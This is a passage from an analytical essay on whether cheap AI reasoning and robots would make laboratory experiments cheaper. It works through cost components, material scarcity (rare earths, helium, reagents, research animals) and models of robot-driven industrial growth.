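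For the first four years the laboratory does the procedure by hand at $50 per run, because that is still cheaper than using the machine. In the fifth year the machine's cost drops to about $45 per run, and the laboratory automates the whole procedure. By the tenth year each run costs about $26. A forecaster with only the first four years of accounts would have seen a constant cost and no automation.

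When a laboratory switches depends on how often it repeats its procedures. At the same prices, a laboratory that does 80 runs between changes of procedure would switch in the second year, and one that does 20 would switch in the tenth. Adoption across a field can therefore look gradual even though each laboratory switches suddenly.

Holland and Davies describe a field in which much of the switch from manual to automated work has yet to happen. They cite a 2017 analysis by Groth and Cox, who found that 89% of the life science articles they examined described at least one manual procedure with an automated alternative. The causes include frequently changing procedures, short-term grants, and a culture of investing in people rather than equipment. Cheaper robots would not remove these obstacles, but a change in how funders pay for equipment could cause many laboratories to switch at about the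 same time.

### Cheaper runs can raise the total bill

When the cost of a run halves, a laboratory's total spending falls only if it does fewer than twice as many runs. A laboratory that goes from 100 runs at $1,000 each to 300 runs at $500 each gets much more data, but its spending rises from $100,000 to $150,000.

Carlson estimates that demand for synthetic DNA grew about as fast as prices fell, so the industry's total sales hardly changed in the decade before 2022. He points out that a company needs very little synthetic DNA once it has settled on a design, because cells can copy the DNA. *DNA storage* cites a market forecast that sales will grow from $3.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2030, which would require demand to grow much faster than prices fall.

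Sequencing has expanded far more. One machine that Carlson describes can read over 30,000 human genomes a year. At $200 each, 30,000 genomes would cost $6 million, less than half the price of a single draft genome in 2006. A research centre can therefore spend more on sequencing than it did in 2006, even though each genome costs far less.

Cheap reasoning could have a similar effect by producing more ideas for experiments that seem worth running. Running them would raise total spending even if the unit cost fell as forecast. It could also lower the unit cost further by spreading set-up costs over more runs and giving suppliers more experience.

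### A ten-year forecast for one experiment

Forecasting each part of the cost separately can avoid some of these problems. The table does this for the $1,000 experiment from the earlier example of free reasoning. It assumes the laboratory repeats exactly the same experiment for ten years. The yearly rates are illustrative, though those for design and analysis roughly match the low and middle estimates for the price of reasoning.

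| Component | Today | Slow fall per year | Cost after ten years | Fast fall per year | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | $200 | 40% | $1 | 80% | under 1 cent |
| Handwork | $400 | 2% | $327 | 20% | $43 |
| Materials | $300 | 0% | $300 | 10% | $105 |
| Equipment | $100 | 2% | $82 | 8% | $43 |
| Total | $1,000 | | $710 | | $191 |

The total cost falls by 3.4% a year in the slow case and 15% in the fast one. Handwork accounts for 55% of the gap between the two totals and materials for 38%, so the rate for handwork would be the most useful one for a forecaster to know in advance. Handwork is the largest cost in the slow case, but materials make up more than half of the remaining cost in the fast one.

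In the fast case, the total cost of an experiment falls by 28% in the first year, mostly because reasoning becomes so much cheaper. Extrapolating the total at that rate for ten years would give $38 instead of $191. The decline slows because reasoning soon costs almost nothing, so further drops in its price barely reduce the total.

The experiment could end up costing even more than in the slow case. If wages and material prices rose by 3% a year and no robot took over the handwork, it would cost about $1,024 after ten years, slightly more than today, even though its reasoning would have become almost free.

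### Which experiments are hard to forecast

The price of reasoning is not easy to forecast either. After ten years, the low and high rates in the table give reasoning prices that differ by a factor of about 59,000, while the totals for the experiment differ by a factor of less than four. But reasoning becomes so cheap at both rates that the difference is only about a dollar for this laboratory, compared with a $284 difference from uncertainty about handwork.

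Reasoning costs also have a shorter record than sequencing costs, and researchers have already had to change the unit of measurement from the token to the completed task. But anyone with access to the models can repeat the measurements, whereas much of the useful information about the cost of experiments is in private accounts. *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014) already reported that useful data and suitable measures were getting harder to find.

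Expert predictions about laboratory automation have not been accurate so far. Holland and Davies found in 2020 that neither the "cybernetic laboratory" described in a 1991 article nor the robotic revolution described in a 2002 article had reached most life science laboratories. They also mention grand predictions by executives of cloud laboratories, who have an interest in the outcome. None of these predictions came from a survey that asked a panel of experts for probabilities and dates, so they are weak evidence of how accurate such a panel would be.

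The cost of some experiments may be no harder to forecast than the cost of digital reasoning. Standard, high-volume services such as sequencing have a measurable unit and a longer record than AI models, although a new method can break the trend. Animal studies and long clinical trials may be easier to forecast than reasoning, because so much of their cost is care, staff and waiting time. Their cost is unlikely to fall tenfold within a few years as long as scientists need the same animals, patients and follow-up.

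The cost of an experiment is hardest to extrapolate for exploratory work in ordinary laboratories. The procedure changes every few dozen runs, a small fall in set-up cost can suddenly make automation worthwhile, and researchers may use the savings to ask harder questions. A price forecast for this kind of work has to be based on a specific procedure, number of runs and standard of evidence.

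## Whether scarce materials keep experiments expensive

Materials cost $300 in the $1,000 experiment, and they would make up three-quarters of the bill if reasoning and handwork became free. Whether they stay expensive depends on why they are expensive now. People call a material scarce in at least four situations.

| Why the material is scarce | Effect on price | How long it lasts | Would cheap reasoning or robots help? |
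|---|---|---|---|
| Too little of an element in the ground | Slow rise as the best deposits run out | Decades | Yes, by making poorer deposits and substitutes usable |
| Too little capacity to produce it | Sharp rise until new plants open | Months to several years | Yes, by making plants cheaper to build and run |
| A few firms or states control the supply | Sharp rise for buyers they exclude | Until they relent or rivals catch up | Only by helping rivals catch up |
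| Few people make a specialised biological material | Constantly high | Until demand grows or small batches get cheaper | A lot for enzymes and antibodies, much less for animals |

A high price also differs from a limit on quantity. If a $5 reagent becomes ten times as expensive, the $1,000 experiment costs $1,045, and hardly any laboratory would cancel it. But if nobody will sell the reagent, the experiment stops. A material's share of the cost shows how much a price rise would matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of being unable to get the material.

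### Metals, oil and the long record of prices

In Binder's analysis of US production data, mining makes up only about 1% of output. If every mineral became ten times as expensive to extract and nothing else changed, total costs would rise by about 9%. Binder concludes that natural resources alone would not stop an automated economy from growing, since there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's.

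He makes an exception for oil, whose cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, although coal and natural gas could last much longer. Laboratories depend on oil partly as the usual raw material for their plastic, but they need very little. A 384-well plate contains roughly 50 grams of polystyrene, worth about 10 cents at $2 a kilogram. If that price rose tenfold, it would add about 90 cents to the $500 per-plate cost of a drug screen.

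Economists have argued for decades about whether minerals get more expensive as people use them up. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought ingenuity would keep resources cheap, made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make them scarce. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total value, adjusted for inflation, had risen after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the value had fallen.

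The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the $1,000 of metal had lost about 58% of its value.

Simon was also lucky with the dates. The bet began after a decade of high commodity prices and ended before China's industrial growth pushed them up again. The investor Jeremy Grantham later calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) applied the bet's terms to ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten of them.

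Longer price records don't prove Ehrlich right either. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010) studied the prices of 25 commodities, some going back to the seventeenth century, and found a significant long-run fall in 11 of them. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2013) found that real commodity prices had risen modestly since 1950, with long booms and slumps around the trend. These findings are compatible, because a price can rise in most decades and still end up lower after a few severe falls.

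For a laboratory, the size of the price trend matters more than its direction. A real rise of 1% a year adds about 10% over a decade to the cost of materials, which is already a small part of the bill. The amount of an element left in the ground therefore seems neither to keep experiments expensive nor to make their cost jump suddenly. Price booms are more of a problem, and they usually happen when demand grows faster than mines and refineries can expand.

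### Magnets in robot motors

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are a good test case of limits on capacity and of control by a single country. Most robot motors contain strong magnets made of iron, boron and the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, which are also rare earths, so the magnets keep their strength when the motor gets hot.

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) lists 20 to 30 or more motors in a humanoid robot. If each contains about 100 grams of magnet, the robot has 2 to 3 kilograms, close to the 2 to 4 kilograms that analysts commonly assume. If magnets cost $80 a kilogram, 3 kilograms would cost $240. The rare-earth oxides would account for about $110 of that at the Chinese prices in SMM's *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (2026), leaving about $130 for making the magnets.

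If magnets became ten times as expensive, the robot would cost $2,160 more. That increase would matter more if the rest of the robot were cheap.

| Cost of the robot today or in future | Magnets' share of cost | Increase if magnets cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (low end of VerWey's range for humanoids) | 0.5% | 4% |
| $10,700 (Todd's price after ten doublings) | 2% | 20% |
| $2,000 (Todd's long-run estimate) | 12% | 108% |

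Magnets would be a serious obstacle to a $2,000 robot, but they would add little to the cost of experiments. Spread over 6,000 working hours, the extra $2,160 comes to 36 cents an hour, or about $1.10 for the three robot-hours that one plate of the drug screen needs.

China dominates the supply of rare earths used in magnets. In 2024 it mined 60% of them and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. It announced much wider controls that October but, after a summit with the United States, suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

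The April licences remain in force despite the pause. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. Buyers of all these materials therefore know the rules only a few weeks ahead.

The effect is clearest when comparing prices for the same material inside and outside China. According to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026), dysprosium oxide in Europe cost about 16 times as much as in China at the end of September, and averaged $3,500 a kilogram that month. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports an even larger gap for yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engine coatings, which cost $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China. Geological scarcity does not explain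 these gaps, because it would raise prices in China too.

Even at its extreme price, dysprosium adds little to the cost of a robot. If dysprosium makes up 2% of the magnets' weight, 3 kilograms of magnets need about 70 grams of the oxide, which costs around $12 in China and $240 in Europe. Neodymium and praseodymium, which the magnets need in much larger amounts, were in surplus. Their price outside China fell below $110 a kilogram, the minimum that the US Department of Defense guarantees to MP Materials, an American mining company.

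The licences matter more as a limit on quantity. In April 2025 Elon Musk told investors that the new magnet rules had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. A robot maker that can't get magnets of the right shape and strength has to stop production or redesign its motors, however little the magnets cost. The total quantity of magnets exported is not a problem at present, though. Polaris Market Research's *Rare Earth Permanent Magnets Market to Reach USD 39.23 Billion by 2034* (2026), a press release from a company that sells market reports, puts China's magnet exports at 6,165 tonnes in September 2026. At 3 kilograms per robot, that would be enough for about two million robots.

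High prices outside China will not bring in new suppliers quickly. A refinery takes years to build, and a lender can't assume that dysprosium will still cost $3,500 when the refinery opens, because China could grant more licences at any time. This is why governments offer price guarantees. Dagens PS's *Metallen som är 346 gånger dyrare i USA än i Kina* reports an International Energy Agency estimate that diversifying supply chains would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. Even with the investments now planned, China would refine 70% to 73% of the world's rare earths in 2035.

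AI might help engineers design magnets without dysprosium or find cheaper ways to separate the metals, and robots might lower the cost of building refineries, but the Chinese government still decides who gets an export licence. For buyers outside China, the licensing rules have caused a price spike that is temporary but may last for years. A laboratory can avoid part of it by buying a finished robot from a Chinese manufacturer.

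Gears are a clearer example of limited manufacturing capacity. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's output of robot parts with the number each robot needs. Cameras and batteries would be plentiful even if robot production grew a hundredfold. The tightest limit is on high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought reducers. Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

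Reducers contain no rare materials, but they are hard to make because the parts have to fit to within micrometres and a few firms have most of the experience. VerWey notes that the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% of the market for its type of precision gear. Denain and Rivière expect total reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A surge in demand for robots could make reducers expensive for a few years, but prices should fall again as factories expand.

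### Helium for laboratory instruments

Helium is a harder case because some instruments cannot work without it. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometers, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules, contain superconducting magnets that must stay extremely cold. The liquid helium that cools them slowly boils away.

Companies produce nearly all helium as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in late February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's only sea route. In March, Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan, the complex that produces Qatar's gas and helium.

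Helium's spot price, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026), a physicist at Northwestern University says his supplier raised its price for liquid helium by about 14% early in the war, to more than $31.70 a litre.

At $31.70 a litre, helium is still a small part of the cost of a measurement. Physics Today's *Erratic helium prices create research havoc* (2017) describes a chemist who needed 1,900 to 2,500 litres a year for three spectrometers, or about 700 litres each. That comes to about $22,000 a year per spectrometer. If a spectrometer measures 5,000 samples a year, the helium costs $4.40 per sample, and tripling the price would add about $9. That increase would be a heavy burden for a small research group, but it would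 hardly change the cost of developing a drug.

Rationing does far more damage. A laboratory at the University of Chicago told CBS News that its supplier would deliver only half the helium it used last year. A spectrometer's magnet has to stay cold all the time, so the laboratory can't make up the shortfall by taking fewer measurements and has to choose which machines to shut down. Suppliers usually serve hospitals and chipmakers first, and research accounts for only about 10% of the world's helium use.

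Recycling can remove this limit on quantity, so that cost is again the constraint. A recovery system captures the helium that boils off, cleans it and turns it back into liquid. Lab Manager reports that the Swiss university ETH Zurich recycles about 85% of its helium. With 80% recovery, the spectrometer that uses 700 litres a year would need only 140 new litres, well below a ration of 350. Chemistry World's *Helium shortages caused by the US–Iran war* found that British chemistry departments had no major problems securing helium, and many credited their recovery systems.

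Helium recovery systems take up space and can be expensive, and their vibrations disturb some sensitive measurements, including NMR at very high magnetic fields. Better engineering could reduce these problems, and robots could make the systems cheaper to build and maintain. Cheap reasoning and labour would therefore help a laboratory that has time to prepare, but would do little for one that will run out of helium next month.

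Supply is recovering slowly. Világgazdaság's *Európának már túl későn jött, de életjeleket mutat a közel-keleti LNG-export* (2026) reports that 31 tankers carried liquefied gas through the strait in October, the most since the war began. Qatar exported 2.7 million tonnes that month, compared with 6.2 million in February. UA.News' *Vitol trader says LNG market retains a risk premium* reports that the crisis still constrains more than two-thirds of Qatar's gas flows. Helium output depends on gas processing, so it is probably well below normal too.

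Destroyed equipment accounts for less than half of the lost helium. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports Qatar's estimate that the damage cut its annual helium exports by 14%, about 5% of world supply, and could take up to five years to repair. The rest should return sooner if ships can pass safely. Before the war, the world could produce more helium than it used. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l’hélium* reports that Algeria produced 11 million cubic metres in 2025 with equipment that could have captured 50 million, because its gas plants ran at less than 40% of capacity.

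Algeria's unused capacity shows a general problem with by-products. A higher helium price gives a company little reason to process more natural gas, because most of its income comes from the gas. Helium supply therefore rises little during shortages. R&D World's *Helium shortage puts lab vacuum technology under pressure* (2026) counts four earlier supply crunches since 2006.

Helium prices may not fall all the way back after each shortage. The chemist with three spectrometers paid $13 a litre in 2017, and a US national laboratory in Physics Today's *Helium prices surge to record levels as shortage continues* (2023) paid $39. These buyers had different contracts, so the two prices don't establish a trend, but general inflation explains only part of the difference between 2017 and 2026. Helium also escapes into space once released, so limited underground supplies could eventually keep prices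 from falling below a certain level. For now, the evidence suggests that prices repeatedly spike for a time above a level most NMR laboratories can afford, and that laboratories that don't recycle their helium face a real risk of shutdown.

### Enzymes, antibodies and research animals

Biological materials are often expensive even without a supply disruption. Antibodies, which researchers use to detect a particular protein, are an extreme example. Suppliers typically charge $300 to $600 for 100 micrograms. At $400, that is $4 million a gram. Drug companies make antibodies in large steel tanks for about $100 a gram, so the research product costs about 40,000 times as much by weight.

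A drug company's manufacturing cost leaves out years of development, while the price of a research antibody includes the cost of finding, testing and storing it, and of selling it in tiny amounts. Even so, the comparison shows that neither the ingredients nor the basic process makes antibodies expensive.

The cost per vial follows the same formula as the cost of an automated procedure. Suppose a supplier spends $20,000 on labour and testing for one batch and $2 on ingredients for each vial. Each vial costs $202 if the supplier sells 100 of them, and $4 if it sells 10,000. Most researchers study proteins that few others need, so suppliers can't count on large sales. But if AI and robots cut the labour and testing costs by 90%, each vial in a batch of 100 would cost $22.

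Testing is a large part of the work of producing antibodies, and suppliers often do too little of it. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 614 commercial antibodies for 65 human proteins and found that more than half failed in at least one common use. A laboratory that buys a faulty antibody also loses the money it spends on experiments that use it, so cheaper testing could save more than the price of the antibody.

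Many enzymes also cost far more to buy than to make. Taq polymerase, which copies DNA in standard genetic tests, comes from bacteria that grow overnight in cheap broth, and many laboratories have made their own since the patents expired. Cell extract, the largest cost in the GPT-5 protein study, also comes from ordinary bacteria, and most of the expense is in growing, breaking open and checking the cells. Some unusual enzymes may not be sold at all, as was the case with several of GPT-5's suggestions. A robotic laboratory that can make small batches cheaply would help with both high prices and missing products.

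Shortages of such reagents can be severe but brief. In the spring of 2020, Covid testing used up the kits that laboratories needed to extract RNA from samples. Some laboratories switched to other chemicals or heated the samples instead, and manufacturers expanded production. The supply of serum from unborn calves, which many laboratories add to the liquid they grow cells in, is less flexible. Like helium, the serum is a by-product, and farmers will not raise more cattle to meet demand for it. Scientists can avoid it only where they have developed a serum-free recipe for their cells.

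Most of the $300 spent on materials in the $1,000 experiment may therefore pay for labour done before they reach the laboratory. If the ingredients cost $100 and making, testing and packing them costs $200, cutting the $200 by 90% would bring materials down to $120. If reasoning and the laboratory's own handwork were also free, the experiment would cost $220, compared with $400 if materials still cost $300. The split is invented, and suppliers might keep part of the saving as profit, but today's high reagent prices are weak evidence that materials must stay expensive.

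Animals are different because they take time to grow. An ordinary laboratory mouse costs about $30 to $40 and can breed within a few months of birth, so breeders can respond quickly to higher demand. Caring for a mouse through a long study costs several times as much as buying it. In the earlier example of mice kept for 2.5 years, care cost about $180 per mouse. Robots could take over much of the feeding and cleaning, but the animals would still need food, space and veterinary care.

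A biological limit can make other kinds of scarcity worse, as it did with laboratory monkeys. China supplied most of the monkeys that US laboratories imported until it stopped exporting them in early 2020, just as vaccine developers needed more. Within about a year the price had more than doubled, to over $10,000 an animal. Cambodia became the main supplier, but in 2022 US prosecutors charged Cambodian officials and others with passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred, and large importers suspended shipments.

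A higher price cannot fill such a gap quickly. Suppose a colony's females start breeding at age four and each raises 0.7 infants a year, half of them female. Even if none died and the breeder sold none, the number of breeding females would take nearly four years to double. Better reasoning could reduce the need for monkeys if it led to tests on human cells that predict a drug's effects equally well, and if regulators accepted those tests. Until then, studies that require monkeys cannot cost less than raising the animals does, and a laboratory that needs 40 but can obtain only 20 may have to wait, however much it is willing to pay.

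## Whether robots that build robots would make physical work cheap

Much of what a laboratory spends on materials and instruments pays for other people's work, such as growing and testing enzymes or machining gears. If robots could do all of that work, including making more robots, the cost of physical work might fall much further than past robot prices suggest.

Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It does about $263,000 worth of work a year and earns back its price in six weeks, so its owner has good reason to buy more. As robots multiply, their owners compete for work, and the price of a robot-hour falls towards the cost of providing it. Factories cannot expand like this today because new machines need workers, which factories cannot produce.

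### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how such growth might begin. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them advice as they work and reorganises whole factories.
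2. **Robots replace the workers.** Eventually robot factories build more robot factories without human help.
3. **Tiny machines take over production.** Small things are faster to build, so engineers make machines smaller and smaller, down to the scale of atoms.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would roughly double what each worker produces, better management would triple what firms produce, and office workers who switch to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

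The threefold gain from management looks too high. The third part of Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, cites US data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more than an average plant from the same inputs. It assumes that AI could close about a third of the gaps between plants.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long it would take the number of robots to double. The first compares the yearly output of factories with their value. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment it used. If all of that output were new factories and machines, manufacturing would reproduce itself in about two years. This leaves out wages, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for them. Better management by AI could make the process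 two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to roughly a year or less.

The second method estimates the doubling time from how quickly a robot pays for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a doubling that fast would require new factories within weeks, and their owners would have to recover the cost of the factories in months instead of ten years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace paid engineers and managers. They trust this method less.

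They also write that the first doublings will probably take "a few years", so their note supports a range of one to several years better than a single figure. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Later doublings would be faster if robots became easier to make. Based on experience curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of robot numbers. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, robot numbers would grow about 500-fold in a little over five years. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that physical systems can reproduce that fast, but they are weak evidence that engineers can build machines that do.

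### Calculating how fast an economy can copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar's first method treats everything a factory makes as machinery, even though some factories make goods, such as cheese, that can't be used to produce machines. Binder avoids this problem with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For aluminium smelting, these purchases might include electricity, ore and machining. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the latest full set of tables is for 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

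The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

An invented economy with two industries shows how the method works. One industry makes steel, and the other makes machines from it.

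- A machine in the steel industry makes 2 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in the machine industry makes 2 new machines a year, and each new machine takes 2 tonnes of steel.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

Suppose the economy starts with 1,500 machines. Its growth depends on how it divides them.

| Machines making steel | Machines making machines | New machines per year | Growth after wear |
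|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 750 | 750 (too little steel) | 40% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 57% |
| 1,250 | 250 | 500 (too few machine makers) | 23% |

The best division puts two-thirds of the machines in the steel industry. The economy then makes 1,000 machines a year and loses 150, a net gain of 57%. If new machines start work immediately, the total doubles every 1.2 years.

If every machine needed a person to run it, growth would end when the economy ran out of people. If robots can run the machines, robots become one more product the economy has to build. If building a robot takes a tenth as many resources as building a machine, the growth rate would fall to 51% and the doubling time would lengthen to 1.4 years.

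For a real economy, Binder solves the same problem with many more industries:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *Bx* is the stock of equipment and buildings they need. The solution is the mix of industries that gives the highest growth rate, *g*.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this equation to 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables. The next table gives the doubling times. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

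| Costs included | Current working hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer mines and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delivery and construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

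The US economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless without workers to run them.

Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. The effect is larger in the series, where a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and the computing they need lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current working hours, though growth is still very fast by historical standards.

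These figures are for factories that keep their 2017 methods. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that changing those methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. For example, companies would no longer need offices for staff and could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose each unit of equipment produces *a* units of new equipment a year, and new equipment starts work after a delay of *τ* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*). With no delay, raising *a* from 1 to 4 cuts the doubling time from about eight months to two. With a six-month delay, the same increase cuts it only from 12 months to five. Binder includes several delays that AI cannot remove, such as the time concrete takes to harden and living things take to grow.

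### What the calculation assumes

Binder's most important assumption is that AI and robots can do all the work of production, though he doesn't think current systems are close to that. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables describe how equipment makes equipment and contain no evidence about whether a robot can repair a plate reader.

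Binder answers the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti by arguing that if a few tasks still needed people, workers from the automated jobs could move to them. A shortage of a particular product is a different problem. In the LessWrong discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that advanced computer chips could hold back growth because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he concedes that he has not investigated this in detail and that grouping chips into a larger industry category could hide the problem. As with helium and rare earths, buyers may be unable to get enough chips even if chips are a small share of costs.

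The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects more generally to growth models of this kind. In the simplest of them, output is proportional to the capital stock raised to a power *α*. Growth continues at the same rate forever if *α* is exactly 1, but gradually slows if *α* is even slightly lower. Binder's model also assumes that doubling every input doubles output.

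How much this matters depends on how far the economy has to grow. If *α* were 0.9, the growth rate would fall by about a fifth by the time the capital stock had grown tenfold, and by half after a thousandfold increase. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that explosive growth could continue indefinitely, but robots could still become cheap.

Governments might also slow growth or forbid it. Binder expects regulation to delay robots without stopping them, because a state that banned them would lose business and power to one that didn't. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces a podcast interview with Binder, describes doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

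The series partly supports that claim. If buildings took about four years to complete, materials would wait two years on average before they became useful, and the doubling time with factories running day and night would be about 1.4 years instead of 0.9. But this calculation covers only slow permits. A government that refuses permits altogether could stop growth within its borders. Binder responds to that problem with a prediction about politics, which cannot be tested with production data.

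### Why physical goods would first become more expensive

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only with the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that mix. The United States, for example, has many houses, shops and offices but makes relatively few machine tools. In the two-industry example, this is like starting with nearly all the machines in the wrong industry.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly industries could grow if people's consumption stayed at today's level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity and other utilities, the slowest of the important industries, would take 4.3 years to double at current working hours, or 2.4 years if all equipment ran day and night. The next doubling would take another 1.9 or 1.4 years, respectively. Construction delays would add to these times. Converting existing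 buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, because most are already in use or, like houses, poorly suited to making machines.

Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive during this period. Investors who could earn back the price of a robot in weeks would outbid everyone else for machinery, metals and construction workers. More people might even work in factories while the boom lasted.

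Laboratories would have to compete with those investors for motors, steel and technicians. Free reasoning cuts the cost of the $1,000 experiment to $800. If equipment and the raw ingredients of its reagents each made up $100 of that, and both doubled in price during the boom, the experiment would cost $1,000 again. The doubling is only an illustration, because Binder does not estimate how large the price rise would be.

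### How many robots factories could build

Denain and Rivière studied how quickly production could rise after a sudden improvement in what robots can do. They left out robots that build robots and assumed that ordinary engineers and workers would run the expansion.

They also looked at earlier surges in demand. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War increased demand, and 2.8-fold a year once it had. Yearly growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. If demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, similar acceleration would take production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

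Denain and Rivière then examined how factories and parts would limit production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost doesn't matter, and usually at least two years in Western countries. An existing American car plant can switch products in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The supply of high-precision gearboxes called reducers would remain the tightest limit, though a surge in demand could raise their output 10- to 30-fold.

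Todd's estimate is far higher, at about a billion robots a year from converted car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms, for a total of 135 billion kilograms. That weight would be enough for 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that converted factories would be half as productive by weight, which leaves about 840 million, and he rounds this to a billion.

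| Basis of the estimate | Humanoids per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Actual production | about 16,000 | 2025 |
| Growth rates from earlier surges | 10–30 million | End of 2030 |
| Factories and parts: clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million | End of 2030 |
| Factories and parts: plausible | 5–10 million | End of 2030 |
| Converted car factories (Todd) | about 1 billion | Perhaps within five years |

Todd's figure is at least 100 times what Denain and Rivière consider plausible. He allows more time, but the main difference is that he estimates by weight, while they count parts. Their typical humanoid contains six planetary reducers, a type of precision gearbox. Making a billion robots a year would take 6 billion of them, 2,000 times the roughly 3 million the world makes now. Car factories could make robot frames with their presses and welding robots, but they couldn't suddenly make that many gearboxes.

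Todd acknowledges that other parts might become the bottleneck and asks readers who know about manufacturing to comment. His figure of a billion robots a year is best read as an estimate of how much metal and general factory capacity exists. He calculates that without converted car factories, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if production doubled every year. If production reached 10 million in 2030 and then doubled every year, it would pass a billion in 2037.

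Robot production can grow very fast at first and still be too small to show whether physical work will become cheap. The robot maker Figure reports that it raised production from one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Even running nonstop at that rate, the factory would make fewer than 9,000 a year.

Robots that build robots could speed up production once there were enough of them. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical ones. In Binder's model, if equipment runs day and night, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The four-year figure is broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates.

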